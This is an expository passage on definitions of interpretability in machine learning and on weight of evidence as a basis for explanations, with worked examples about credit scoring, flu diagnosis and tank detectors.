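Accuracy matters because few hospitals or courts would adopt a readable model that made many more mistakes. Rudin argues that readable models are not generally less accurate, at least when their features are meaningful. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

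Rudin, who opposes post-hoc explanation, uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the opaque one, as LIME's simple formula does. Rudin first argues that if the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. If it agrees with the original only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong.

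A model that closely imitates another does not necessarily explain it, because two models can give the same answers using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, but nonlinearly. Both are correlated with race, so a linear model could use race to approximate their nonlinear effects.

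An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

The dilemma does not apply to every post-hoc explanation, because some do not imitate the model. For example, "One fewer missed payment would have been enough" is either true or false of the bank's formula. Anyone with access to the formula can check the claim with a single run, but nobody could use it in place of the formula. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies, since this one doesn't mention income or debts.

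Rudin's own definition also includes some models that nobody can read. For example, engineers can build a network with ten million parameters that never lowers a score when income rises. The network respects a known fact about lending, so it belongs at the lightly constrained end of the spectrum Rudin describes, but its form doesn't help applicants understand their score.

### Finding the mechanism inside

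Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take the unreadable network as given and try to discover how it works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare this aim with explanation in biology. Biologists explain how a cell makes proteins by describing its parts, what each part does, and how these activities combine. Explanations of this kind are mainly for other researchers, who test and revise them like any scientific hypothesis.

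A successful explanation lets researchers predict how interfering with a network will change its output. They might switch off one component, or replace its activity with activity from a different input, and see whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism implies. This is a stronger test than asking whether the explanation sounds right, and it does not require a small network.

It is hard to decide what the parts are. Single neurons often have no clear role. Many researchers therefore look for signals spread over many neurons. They call these signals features, though they are not input variables. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the original network's activity as a combination of a few signals from a large dictionary. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a signal into several more specific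 ones.

Many researchers regard this splitting as a fault and hope to find the one true set of parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that such a set exists. Biologists study molecules, cells and whole animals without having to decide which level is the real one. The best way to divide a network into parts may likewise depend on whether the researcher wants to control its output or detect deception. If so, there are several correct explanations of how a network works, and a definition of interpretability has to specify the purpose of the explanation.

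Researchers may also know the mechanism without knowing what it responds to. Suppose they trace the tank network's output to an internal signal that is strong whenever the sky is grey. In the training photographs, the signal was just as strong whenever the tank was hostile. They would need pictures of hostile tanks in sunshine to learn whether the signal represents grey skies or hostile tanks. Williams and colleagues connect such cases to the old philosophical question of what makes a brain signal represent cats rather than cat-shaped things.

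Nor would even a complete mechanism tell Lucie whether her late card payments have any bearing on whether she would repay a mortgage.

### Evidence from the model

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a second NIST report, also uses the word "evidence", but in a different sense from Leslie's definition. It requires an explainable system to deliver "accompanying evidence or reason(s)" for its outputs or processes. This principle alone sets no quality standard, so the evidence may be wrong or unintelligible. Two other principles require that the intended audience understand the explanation and that it correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth restricts the system to operating under the conditions it was designed for and only when its confidence in the output is sufficient.

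The letter about "employment stability" would meet the requirement to give reasons, but not the requirement that they be accurate. The explanation "Because of the clouds" would meet both, and anyone can understand it. Phillips and colleagues distinguish an explanation's accuracy from the decision's accuracy, so the evidence only has to concern what the system did. The restriction on operating conditions might keep the tank network out of use, but only if its makers had noticed that each kind of tank appeared in only one kind of weather in the training data.

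Broniatowski also co-wrote this report. Five months earlier, in the same standards body's report on psychology, Broniatowski had used "explanation" more narrowly, to mean an account of the mechanism.

In *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues offer a framework for biomedicine that defines evidence as any objective information that comes from the model, such as its parameters. An interpretation assigns a meaning to the evidence. Applying the interpretation to the evidence gives an explanation if the result answers somebody's "why" question.

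Separating evidence from its interpretation helps to locate mistakes. Many language models use attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each word contributes to the next stage of the computation. Researchers commonly interpreted these weights as showing how important each word was to the output. Rizzo and colleagues report that later work disproved this interpretation, though nobody disputes the weights themselves.

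Rizzo and colleagues also suggest a way to score the faithfulness of an explanation:

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

For each step i of the computation, εᵢ is the evidence's explanatory potential, or how much of the model it can account for, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. For attention weights, the potential is the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. If the layer holds 2 million of the model's 100 million parameters, ε is 0.02, and even a perfect interpretation scores no more than 2% of the maximum. That seems too harsh when a small part of the model determined the outcome.

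In Rizzo and colleagues' framework, the −40 in the bank's formula is evidence of how the model works, whereas Leslie's definition requires the missed payment itself to be evidence that the applicant will not repay. A hospital could therefore satisfy Rizzo and colleagues' definition without knowing whether its model's decisions have a sound medical basis. Rizzo and colleagues recognise this gap. They distinguish explaining a model from explaining the world its data describe, and call for methods that do both.

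### Whether to look for a definition at all

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) attributes some of the confusion to machine learning researchers, who took the word "explanation" from fields where it already had a fairly well-defined meaning. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses that older meaning and argues that neural networks are already explainable.

Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of explanation. Explaining something might mean deducing it from a law and the circumstances, showing that a statistical law makes it probable, tracing the causal processes behind it, or describing the mechanism that produces it. Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation of any of these kinds is still an explanation however complex it is. If a conclusion follows from five premises, replacing one of them with a thousand more detailed premises makes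 the argument harder to understand but no less valid.

On this view, Lucie's bank explained her score when it showed her the network's whole calculation, but she didn't understand the explanation and needed an interpretation of it. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. The new explanation may replace all or part of the original, cover every output or only some, and match the original exactly or approximately.

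Erasmus and colleagues hold that something is an explanation only if it accurately maps onto the world, which makes approximate interpretations a problem for their account. LIME's formula, for example, matches the network only roughly, and only for applicants similar to the one in question. Erasmus and colleagues would need to say how rough the match can be before the formula stops being an explanation.

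The philosopher Andrés Páez proposes aiming directly at understanding. A traditional explanation has to be true, and Páez thinks people often cannot give a true explanation of an opaque model. But they can gain understanding from simplified models that are not strictly true, just as a map of an underground railway helps passengers even though it gets the distances wrong. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the traditional accounts do apply to neural networks, so true explanations are available. Páez could accept this and still point out that a true explanation with 150,000 weights did not help Lucie. The risk in his proposal is that people may feel they understand a decision when the simplified model has misled them.

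Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, considers the search for a definition misguided. Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. Looking for a definition also narrows the choice of solutions to ways of making models more transparent. For example, a bank that worries about discrimination could compare how often its model wrongly refuses men and women, without anyone having to read the model. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also starts from the purposes interpretability is meant to serve. Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together.

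Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that other solutions exist but see no reason to stop defining terms that people often confuse. Lipton offers a workable compromise, which is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say which definition they mean and show that the model meets it. Definitions also matter in law. Palacio and colleagues fear that companies could exploit the vagueness of the European "right to an explanation" to avoid it altogether. Krishnan's argument is also weaker for individual decisions than for systems as a whole, because a comparison of error rates between groups does not explain why a particular tenant's rent money has stopped.

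### New definitions in 2026

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that whether a model is interpretable always depends on who is using it. They describe a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time for reasoning, and set three conditions that a model must meet to be interpretable to that user.

The model has to use each concept as the user does. If z is an object, g is a change that makes it larger in the user's eyes, and c is the model's score for "size", then c(g·z) must be greater than c(z). The output f must also depend only on the concepts, so f(g·z) = f(z) for any change g that leaves all the concepts unchanged. Changing the background of a picture, for example, should not affect whether the model recognises an apple. Finally, the model has to combine the concepts in ways that the user can follow, which excludes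 a rule with a thousand conditions even if it is well defined.

Engineers can turn each condition into a quantity to reduce during training, or build the network so that it cannot break the condition. Barbiero and colleagues built language models this way that performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. This extends Rudin's claim about tabular data to text.

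None of the three conditions concerns evidence. A tank detector that used "cloudy" exactly as its user does, depended on that concept alone, and applied the single rule "if cloudy, then hostile" would be fully interpretable by these conditions. Barbiero and colleagues present their theory as a template: different premises give different theories, as different postulates give different geometries. A user who cared about evidence could therefore add a condition about it, but would have to supply that condition themselves.

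Gambhir and colleagues treat a model's connection with the world as separate from its interpretability. Physicists can interpret a model if they can work out how it turns inputs into outputs. They can explain it only if they can then relate what they found to knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if its constant had a different value, although it would no longer describe our universe. The rule about clouds is interpretable, but nothing that soldiers know about enemy tanks explains it.

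Explainability in this sense is the rival closest to Leslie's definition. The two differ slightly because a pattern can be good evidence before anyone can connect it with existing knowledge, as when a model finds signs of cancer that no radiologist recognises. Gambhir and colleagues count observational data as knowledge of the subject, so a study of earlier patients might provide that connection. Some models are also hard to classify. Gambhir and colleagues list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable, but they note that its design uses the biological fact that parts of a protein that lie close together have related histories of mutation.

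In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can reach a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an outcome understandable. The account should give reasons or causes only where the evidence warrants them. Zhong also asks researchers to record each claim's sources, assumptions and limitations, which would help someone dispute an explanation. These working definitions don't provide a scale of measurement, so two people could follow them and still disagree about whether a particular applicant had understood enough.

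### A linear model with ten thousand features

Suppose the bank replaces its three-feature score with a linear formula of 10,000 features, all with ordinary names, such as the applicant's spending on groceries in a given month. The refused applicant again scores 460, which is 40 points short. No single feature, even at its most favourable value, would have added more than half a point.

Changing the result would therefore have required at least 80 features to be different, and a vast number of combinations would have been enough. By Halpern and Pearl's account each minimal combination is a cause, but nobody could keep even one in mind. Simulating the model is no easier, since a person who spent ten seconds on each feature would need almost 28 hours to work out one applicant's score. But they could say at once how an extra £100 of grocery spending would change it, because that takes a single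 coefficient. So volunteers would fail one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tasks and pass another with the same model.

Lipton uses high-dimensional linear models to show that whether linear models are interpretable depends on the definition. These models lose simulatability, but they keep decomposability if their features are meaningful. They generally keep algorithmic transparency too, but if a bank fits a model with 10,000 features to records of fewer than 10,000 borrowers, many different sets of coefficients may fit the data equally well unless its engineers add a rule for choosing between them.

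Because the score is a sum, the bank can make the formula easier to understand without approximating, by adding up the contributions within each topic. Compared with a typical successful applicant on 570 points, this applicant might have lost 70 points on payment history and 40 on spending. In Erasmus and colleagues' terms, this is an exact interpretation of an unwieldy explanation. The topic totals may also hide large contributions that cancel each other out.

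Under Leslie's definition, the totals by topic could serve as premises about the applicant, but the bank would also need repayment records to show that such totals indicate a risk of default. The formula and the applicant are the same throughout the table below, so the verdicts differ only because of the definitions.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the cause (Biran and Cotton) | Fails for most observers | At least 80 features would have had to differ |
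| Understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Depends on the task | People can predict the effect of one change but not the whole score |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Fails | One score takes almost 28 hours |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Passes | Every feature has an ordinary meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Passes with enough data | Training then has a single solution |
| Readable form (Rudin) | Mostly fails | The formula is additive but far from sparse |
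| Mechanism (Williams and colleagues) | Passes | Researchers can predict the effect of any intervention |
| Evidence or reasons (Phillips and colleagues) | Depends on the audience | A full list of contributions is accurate, but an applicant could not understand it |
| Evidence plus interpretation (Rizzo and colleagues) | Passes for experts | The coefficients describe the whole model, once the features share a scale |
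| Explanation (Erasmus and colleagues) | Passes | The score follows from the formula and the data |
| Interpretation (Erasmus and colleagues) | Passes | Totals by topic are easier to understand |
| Understanding by any route (Páez) | Can pass | A simplified summary may be enough |
| Three conditions for a limited user (Barbiero and colleagues) | Fails | No person can reason with 10,000 terms |
| Structure (Gambhir and colleagues) | Passes in part | The form is simple, but a full description takes 10,000 numbers |
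| Link to knowledge of the subject (Gambhir and colleagues) | Open | Someone has to relate the coefficients to what lenders know |
| Meaningful understanding (Zhong) | Depends on the observer | An analyst may understand what an applicant does not |
| Evidence for the conclusion (Leslie) | Open | The bank has to show that the factors indicate a risk of default |

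## Measuring how strongly a factor counts as evidence

The *weight of evidence* measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the logarithm of the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose that 40% of borrowers who defaulted had missed two payments, compared with 10% of those who repaid. The ratio is 4, so the weight is positive and two missed payments are evidence of default. A negative weight would favour repayment, and a weight of zero would mean that the observation is irrelevant to the choice between the two hypotheses.

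### Odds, ratios and logarithms

In an invented example of the calculation, 10% of patients at a clinic have flu. One patient has a fever and a cough, and was vaccinated against flu in the autumn. A model outputs "flu" or "not flu", whichever is more probable.

The odds of flu are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that they don't. Before anyone examines this patient, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. By Bayes' theorem, learning that the patient has a fever multiplies the odds by 4. That makes them 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The other two facts work in the same way.

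| Fact about the patient | Probability if flu | Probability if not flu | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | +1.39 |
| Cough | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | +1.10 |
| Vaccinated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| All three | | | 4.8 | +1.57 |

The last row assumes that the three facts are independent of one another, both among patients with flu and among patients without it. In symbols, the weight of evidence that e provides for a hypothesis h is

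woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

"Prior" means before taking the evidence into account and "posterior" means afterwards. For this patient the sum is −2.20 + 1.57 = −0.63. The odds are now 0.53, the probability of flu is 0.35, and the model's output is "not flu".

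The evidence favours flu, but the model is still right to reject it, as counting patients shows. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have flu, and 144 of those have a fever and a cough and have been vaccinated. Of the 9,000 without flu, 270 have the same combination. This combination is 4.8 times as common among patients with flu, but most patients who have it do not have flu, because the clinic sees nine times as many patients without flu as with it.

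If an explanation gave this patient only the three weights, their total would favour flu but the verdict would be against it. The patient also needs the base rate, which is the 10% of patients who have flu regardless of symptoms. If an outbreak raised the base rate to 20%, the same three facts would have the same weights, but the probability of flu would be 55% and the output would be "flu".

### From codebreaking to a definition

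In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about weights of evidence, treating independent arguments as things to add up, like weights on a pair of scales. The statistician I. J. Good originally thought that a mistake had kept Peirce from the correct definition of weight of evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that Peirce had made a mistake, but thought it was a different one. Levi also pointed out that Peirce opposed the Bayesian approach, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses.

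Alan Turing arrived at the idea independently in 1941, while working on German naval codes at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In his 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good recalls telling Turing that the method was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, to which Turing replied, "I suppose so". The codebreakers recorded their scores on sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing named the unit of evidence the ban. One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4, and Good considered it roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive. In these units, the patient's fever provides 6 decibans of evidence, and all three facts together provide almost 7. At Bletchley, Good suggested rounding scores to the nearest half-deciban, which saved the staff a lot of writing and eyestrain.

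After the war, Good developed the idea in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), whose first draft Turing had read. Good's later survey argues that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three requirements. First, the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its rival. Second, the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. Third, the weight of two pieces of evidence together should equal the weight of one plus the weight of the other given the first.

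Good shows why the rise in probability, though simpler, fails as a measure of how strong evidence is. Raising a probability from 50% to 75% takes evidence that triples the odds. Raising it by the same 25 points from 75% takes conclusive evidence, and from 90% it is impossible. The same evidence can also produce different rises. The patient's fever raised the probability of flu by 21 points, from 10% to 31%. With the same weight of 1.39, it would have raised a probability of 50% by 30 points, to 80%.

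A correctly calculated weight of evidence can still favour a false hypothesis. Turing proved that the expected weight in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, so evidence helps on average. Good calculates how much the weight varies around its average, assuming a normal distribution. If the average is 16 decibans (a factor of 40), the weight has a one in six chance of being less than 4 decibans (a factor of 2.5) and a one in 740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. A patient could therefore receive an accurate explanation that shows strong evidence for an illness they do not have.

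The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight of evidence" for a quantity that increases with every relevant fact, whether favourable or not, as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld explained in a comment on Good's survey. The patient's vaccination, which lowers Good's total, would therefore raise Keynes's. Good's weight doesn't show how much information it is based on. The likelihood ratio of 4 for fever gives a weight of 1.39 whether it was estimated from twenty patients or twenty thousand, so an explanation still needs the error bars that Leslie asks for.

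### Balance sheets of evidence

In the 1980s the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the physician Robin Knill-Jones used weights of evidence to help doctors diagnose stomach complaints. Their system listed findings in favour of a diagnosis on one side of a balance sheet and findings against it on the other. A later, similar balance sheet for knee surgery multiplies the weights by 100 to avoid decimals. A knee that locks adds 172, an unstable knee adds 88, and the absence of swelling subtracts 62. The entry for the base rate is −10. All the entries add up to +195, which means log odds of 1.95 and an 88% probability of surgery.

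Adding up entries can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the clinic records both "temperature above 38°C" and "feels hot", and these always occur together. Adding 1.39 for each, rather than once, raises the vaccinated patient's probability of flu from 35% to 68% and changes the output to "flu", although the second entry adds no information. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones reduced this problem by fitting a logistic regression (a linear formula for log odds) to the simple weights, which shrinks those that overlap. Other doctors adopted the method, and *Making better decisions* (*British Medical Journal*, 1990) explains how to construct clinical scoring systems with it.

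Brett Poulin and colleagues applied the same kind of display to machine learning in 2006. Their system, ExplainD, works with any classifier that reaches its result by adding up contributions from features. A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as "flu". One example is naïve Bayes, which, like the flu table, adds up weights of evidence as if all the features were independent. Users can see each contribution, try changing the features and, where possible, trace a contribution back to the training data. Tracing comes close to Leslie's premise about other cases, because it lets users check why a feature counts as evidence.

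But some of what ExplainD displays as evidence is not evidence in Good's sense. ExplainD also covers linear support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes without estimating probabilities. In these models, the factors' contributions add up to a score, but they are not logarithms of likelihood ratios. They show which factors moved the score, as the coefficients in the bank's formula do.

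### How people explain things to each other

Spiegelhalter recommended weight of evidence again in a 2018 lecture on making algorithms trustworthy. The method that followed combines it with research on how people explain things. Miller examined more than 250 publications on that subject and drew four main conclusions.

Because people ask for comparisons, the alternative they have in mind determines which facts are relevant. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "fly" instead of "beetle", the answer is that the animal has five eyes and beetles have two. The number of legs is irrelevant because both have six. If the alternative is a bee, the answer is that the animal has no stinger and a different number of wings. Experiments suggest that people do imagine such alternatives. In one that Miller describes, volunteers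 judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, and an eye tracker showed that they followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

People rarely want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and biases affect which ones they choose. They also adjust an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

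The remaining conclusion is awkward for any measure based on probability. Miller finds that mentioning probabilities is less effective than mentioning causes, and that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. The weight of −0.92 for vaccination is such a generalisation, and it becomes much easier to accept when a doctor adds that the vaccine protects against infection.

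### Five principles

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turn findings like these into five design principles:

1. Explanations should be contrastive, so that they show why the model predicted flu instead of, for example, a cold.
2. They should be exhaustive, which means giving grounds for rejecting every alternative.
3. They should be modular and compositional, breaking the prediction into simple parts.
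4. They should rely on quantities that are easy to understand.
5. They should be parsimonious and include only the most relevant facts.

The principles draw on Miller and several philosophers, but none of the principles reflects Miller's point about causes and probabilities. The second and fifth principles also conflict. A cough fits many illnesses, so an exhaustive explanation of a flu diagnosis has to address all of them, but a parsimonious one should leave most of them out.

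Weight of evidence suits the first and third principles because it always compares two hypotheses and can be divided into parts. Its fit with the fourth is less certain. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people's confidence was proportional to log odds, but they also recommend testing whether the intended users understand the numbers. Their tutorial for users also mixes units, which could confuse readers. It gives the logarithm of 2 as 0.30, the base 10 value, but its table of strengths uses natural logarithms, in which the value is 0.69.

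*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, listed slightly different requirements. One was that explanations keep base rates separate from the evidence about the particular case, because David Eddy had found that most doctors, when asked to interpret a test for breast cancer, gave probabilities about ten times too high. The 2021 list replaces this requirement with the one for understandable quantities, although the method still displays the base rate separately. The flu example suggests that the original requirement should have stayed on the list, since a patient could understand all three weights and still be confused by the result.

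### Ruling out classes step by step

A model that chooses between flu and a hundred thousand other diseases needs more than one comparison. Comparing flu with everything else at once would teach a doctor little. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore break the explanation into steps:

1. Start with all the classes that the model can predict.
2. Divide them into a group that contains the predicted class and a group to rule out, such as viral and bacterial diseases.
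3. Calculate the prior log odds of the first group against the second.
4. Calculate the weight of each feature for this comparison, given the features already counted, and add up the weights.
5. Show the user the prior, the weights and the total, then repeat the process with the group that remains until only the predicted class is left.

If nobody has supplied a natural way to divide the classes, the algorithm looks for the division that gives the greatest weight of evidence for the group containing the predicted class, with a penalty for groups that are far from half the remaining classes. Halving the classes at each step would narrow a hundred thousand diseases to one in about 17 steps. The paper does not discuss a drawback of this rule, which is that it favors comparisons with strong evidence for the prediction, so the user may see only the most convincing ones.

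In a worked example from the tool's materials, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, sorts news articles into six categories. It gives one article a 75% probability of being about business.

| Kept | Ruled out | Prior log odds | Weight of evidence | Posterior log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
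| Business, social media | World | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Business | Social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The three results convert to probabilities of 88%, 98% and 87%, which multiply to give the model's 75%. In the last step the prior matters slightly more than the evidence, which a single score for each feature would not have shown. The data contain 6,258 business articles and only 2,323 about social media, so the model would favour business even if this article's features were neutral.

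There can be as many features as classes, so the method also lets engineers group features. Cough and shortness of breath might form a "respiratory" group, and neighbouring pixels in an image might form a patch. In 2019, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had already sorted 30 measurements from a set of breast cancer samples into ten groups. In one case, the base rate and the size of the cells counted slightly against a malignant tumour, but the model predicted one because the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly in favour. Grouping can also prevent double counting if the engineers estimate the probability of the whole group together. If they add up separate weights instead, as with "feels hot" and the high temperature, the total still counts the same evidence twice.

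To keep explanations short, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest hiding weights below a threshold, and mention 2 as a rule of thumb from Good. That would hide all three facts in the flu example, although together they raise the probability from 10% to 35%. Their table of strengths would still class fever as "substantial" evidence, but it classes anything below 1.15, including the cough, as "not worth mentioning". Such thresholds work badly when a prediction rests on many small pieces of evidence.

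The weight of one piece of evidence can easily be confused with the running total. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) uses weight of evidence to explain a program that infers where someone is going from their movements, with a formula that assumes all goals are equally likely beforehand. In an example on a grid, the scores for goal 2 against goal 1 after four successive moves are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. The system answers "Why goal 2?" by naming the last move, because it has the highest score. But the scores are running totals, and the moves' separate contributions are 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The last move was therefore the weakest evidence for goal 2 against goal 1, although it does help rule out goal 3, which the earlier moves did not.

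### Estimating weights for a black box

Calculating a weight requires the probability of each feature given the class. Naïve Bayes contains these probabilities, so its weights are the numbers it adds up to reach an output. Most models give only the probability of the class given the features. Logistic regression is an intermediate case because its total weight of evidence is its linear score minus the prior log odds, but dividing that total between features requires an assumption, the simplest being that the features do not interact.

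For a black-box model, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues run many inputs through the model, record its predictions, and fit a second model that estimates how common each feature is among the cases in each predicted class. Engineers need to do this only once, whereas LIME fits a new formula for every explanation. The second model is fitted to the predictions rather than the true labels because the aim is to explain the black box, not the disease.

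As a result, a feature can get a weight even if the model ignores it. Suppose that a model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever and ignores everything else. Some patients with a fever have flu, so coughs are more common among patients with a fever. With the figures in the flu table, 48% of the patients the model labels "flu" have a cough, compared with 32% of the others. If the second model treats features separately, as naïve Bayes does, it gives a cough a weight of 0.43, although changing the cough would never change the prediction. Estimating the weight of a cough given the fever would correctly produce zero, but such estimates are harder to make and depend on the order in which the method takes the features.

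In 2019, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues adopted Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability, which is about understanding causes. But a cough is not in any sense a cause of this model's decisions. An explanation that mentioned the cough would also fail to meet Leslie's definition, which allows only factors that determined the outcome.

### The tests of estimation and robustness

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested whether a second model can recover the correct weights. They generated artificial data and trained a naïve Bayes classifier on 1,000 examples, so that they could calculate the true weights directly. They then treated the classifier as a black box, fitted the second model to varying numbers of its predictions, and compared estimated and true weights for ten test cases. They measured the size of the errors and whether the features were ranked correctly by importance. Estimates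 improved with more samples and gradually worsened as the number of features grew.

The result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the second model was also naïve Bayes and so made the same assumptions as the model it was imitating. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure the error that arises when those assumptions are wrong. That could be the main source of error with a neural network, whose features interact.

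The other test compared the method's robustness with that of LIME and SHAP. If two patients are almost identical, their explanations should be similar too. For an input x₀, the researchers searched nearby inputs x for the largest value of

L = ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

where E is the list of scores that make up the explanation. A large L means that a small change in the input can greatly alter the explanation. A value near zero means that the explanation hardly responds to the input. The researchers considered values below 1 but clearly above 0 preferable in most settings. They trained naïve Bayes classifiers on standard public datasets and repeated the test ten times for each dataset and method. On all but one dataset, weight of evidence came as close to the ideal as LIME and SHAP did, or closer.

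This comparison is weaker than it looks, because L depends on the units of the explanation. Switching from natural logarithms to bans would divide every L for weight of evidence by 2.3 without changing the information in the explanation. LIME and SHAP use different units, since they divide up the predicted probability. A value near 1 therefore has no special meaning across methods. The classifiers were also the type that best suits weight of evidence. Even a fair test of robustness would not show that an explanation is correct, because a method that always gave fever as the main factor would be perfectly stable.

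Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend their method mainly for models that calculate feature probabilities internally, for logistic regression and similar models, and for choices between many classes. They consider it of limited use for images, where feature probabilities are hard to estimate, and they do not present it as better than the other methods in general. They also interviewed ten practitioners who tried the tool, most of whom had trouble with prior probabilities.

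### Evidence against which rival, and about what?

Leslie's definition gives no way to tell strong evidence from weak, but weight of evidence does. Its sign gives the direction of the evidence and its size gives the strength. Calculating it requires naming a rival hypothesis.

The weight of a factor can change with the choice of rival. "Not flu" covers many conditions. Suppose a fifth of the patients without flu have bronchitis, and that 60% of those with bronchitis have a fever and 90% have a cough. Among the other patients without flu, the figures are 10% and 15%. These numbers average out to the 20% and 30% in the flu table, so a cough still has a weight of 1.10 for flu against "not flu". Against bronchitis its weight is zero, because a cough is equally common in both illnesses. The original table would therefore mislead a patient who asks "Why flu and not bronchitis?" Similarly, a tenant's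 change of employer may be evidence of an overpayment rather than a correct payment, but not of an overpayment rather than an underpayment.

The same example shows how easily the independence assumption can fail. Even if fever and cough are independent within each illness, they are not independent among all the patients without flu, because a patient with one of them is more likely to have bronchitis and therefore the other. The two occur together in 12% of these patients, twice the 6% that independence implies. Their joint likelihood ratio is therefore 6 instead of 12, and if the effect of vaccination stays the same, the patient's probability of flu is 21% instead of 35%. Good notes that independence usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, and "not flu" is a mixture.

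The base rate similarly depends on which group it describes. Good observes that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if we treat them as anyone in the world than if we know they live in the town where the crime took place. The 10% of patients with flu might be the figure for the whole year or for January. An explanation has to specify the group its base rate describes so that users can tell whether it applies to them.

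Even when the rival hypothesis, the dependencies and the base rate are all correct, the weights may describe the model's decisions rather than the facts it is meant to judge. Suppose that clouds appear in 199 out of every 200 photographs that the tank network labels "hostile", but in only one out of every 200 that it labels "friendly". The likelihood ratio is 199 and the weight is 5.3, which counts as "decisive" in the 2021 table of strengths. That weight accurately describes how the network sorts photographs, but on a battlefield where clouds are equally common over both armies, their weight as evidence about whether a tank is hostile is zero.

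Leslie's definition needs the second kind of weight, which someone has to estimate from actual outcomes. In the council's audit of benefit claims, for example, 10% of all claims were overpaid, compared with 38% of those that scored nine. A score of nine therefore raises the odds of an overpayment from 0.11 to 0.61, which is a factor of 5.5 and a weight of 1.7. This figure is based on the overpayments that auditors found, so it would remain informative even if the model's probabilities were badly wrong, provided that the audited claims were typical. But it is the weight of the score as a whole. To learn how much the out-of-date record contributes, the council would have to count such records among both the overpaid claims and those that were in order.

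## Factors that drive a decision without being evidence for it

The council knows to count out-of-date records because it can see from its points system that the model uses them. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so engineers change the inputs and record what happens to the output. A factor that changes the output helped determine it, but it may not be evidence for the conclusion, or it may be evidence only in combination with something else.

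### How the usual methods find determining factors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which, as described earlier, fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs for altered copies of one case. It alters a text by deleting words at random and a photograph by greying out patches. If f is the model, g the formula and z a copy, LIME searches for the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

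Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

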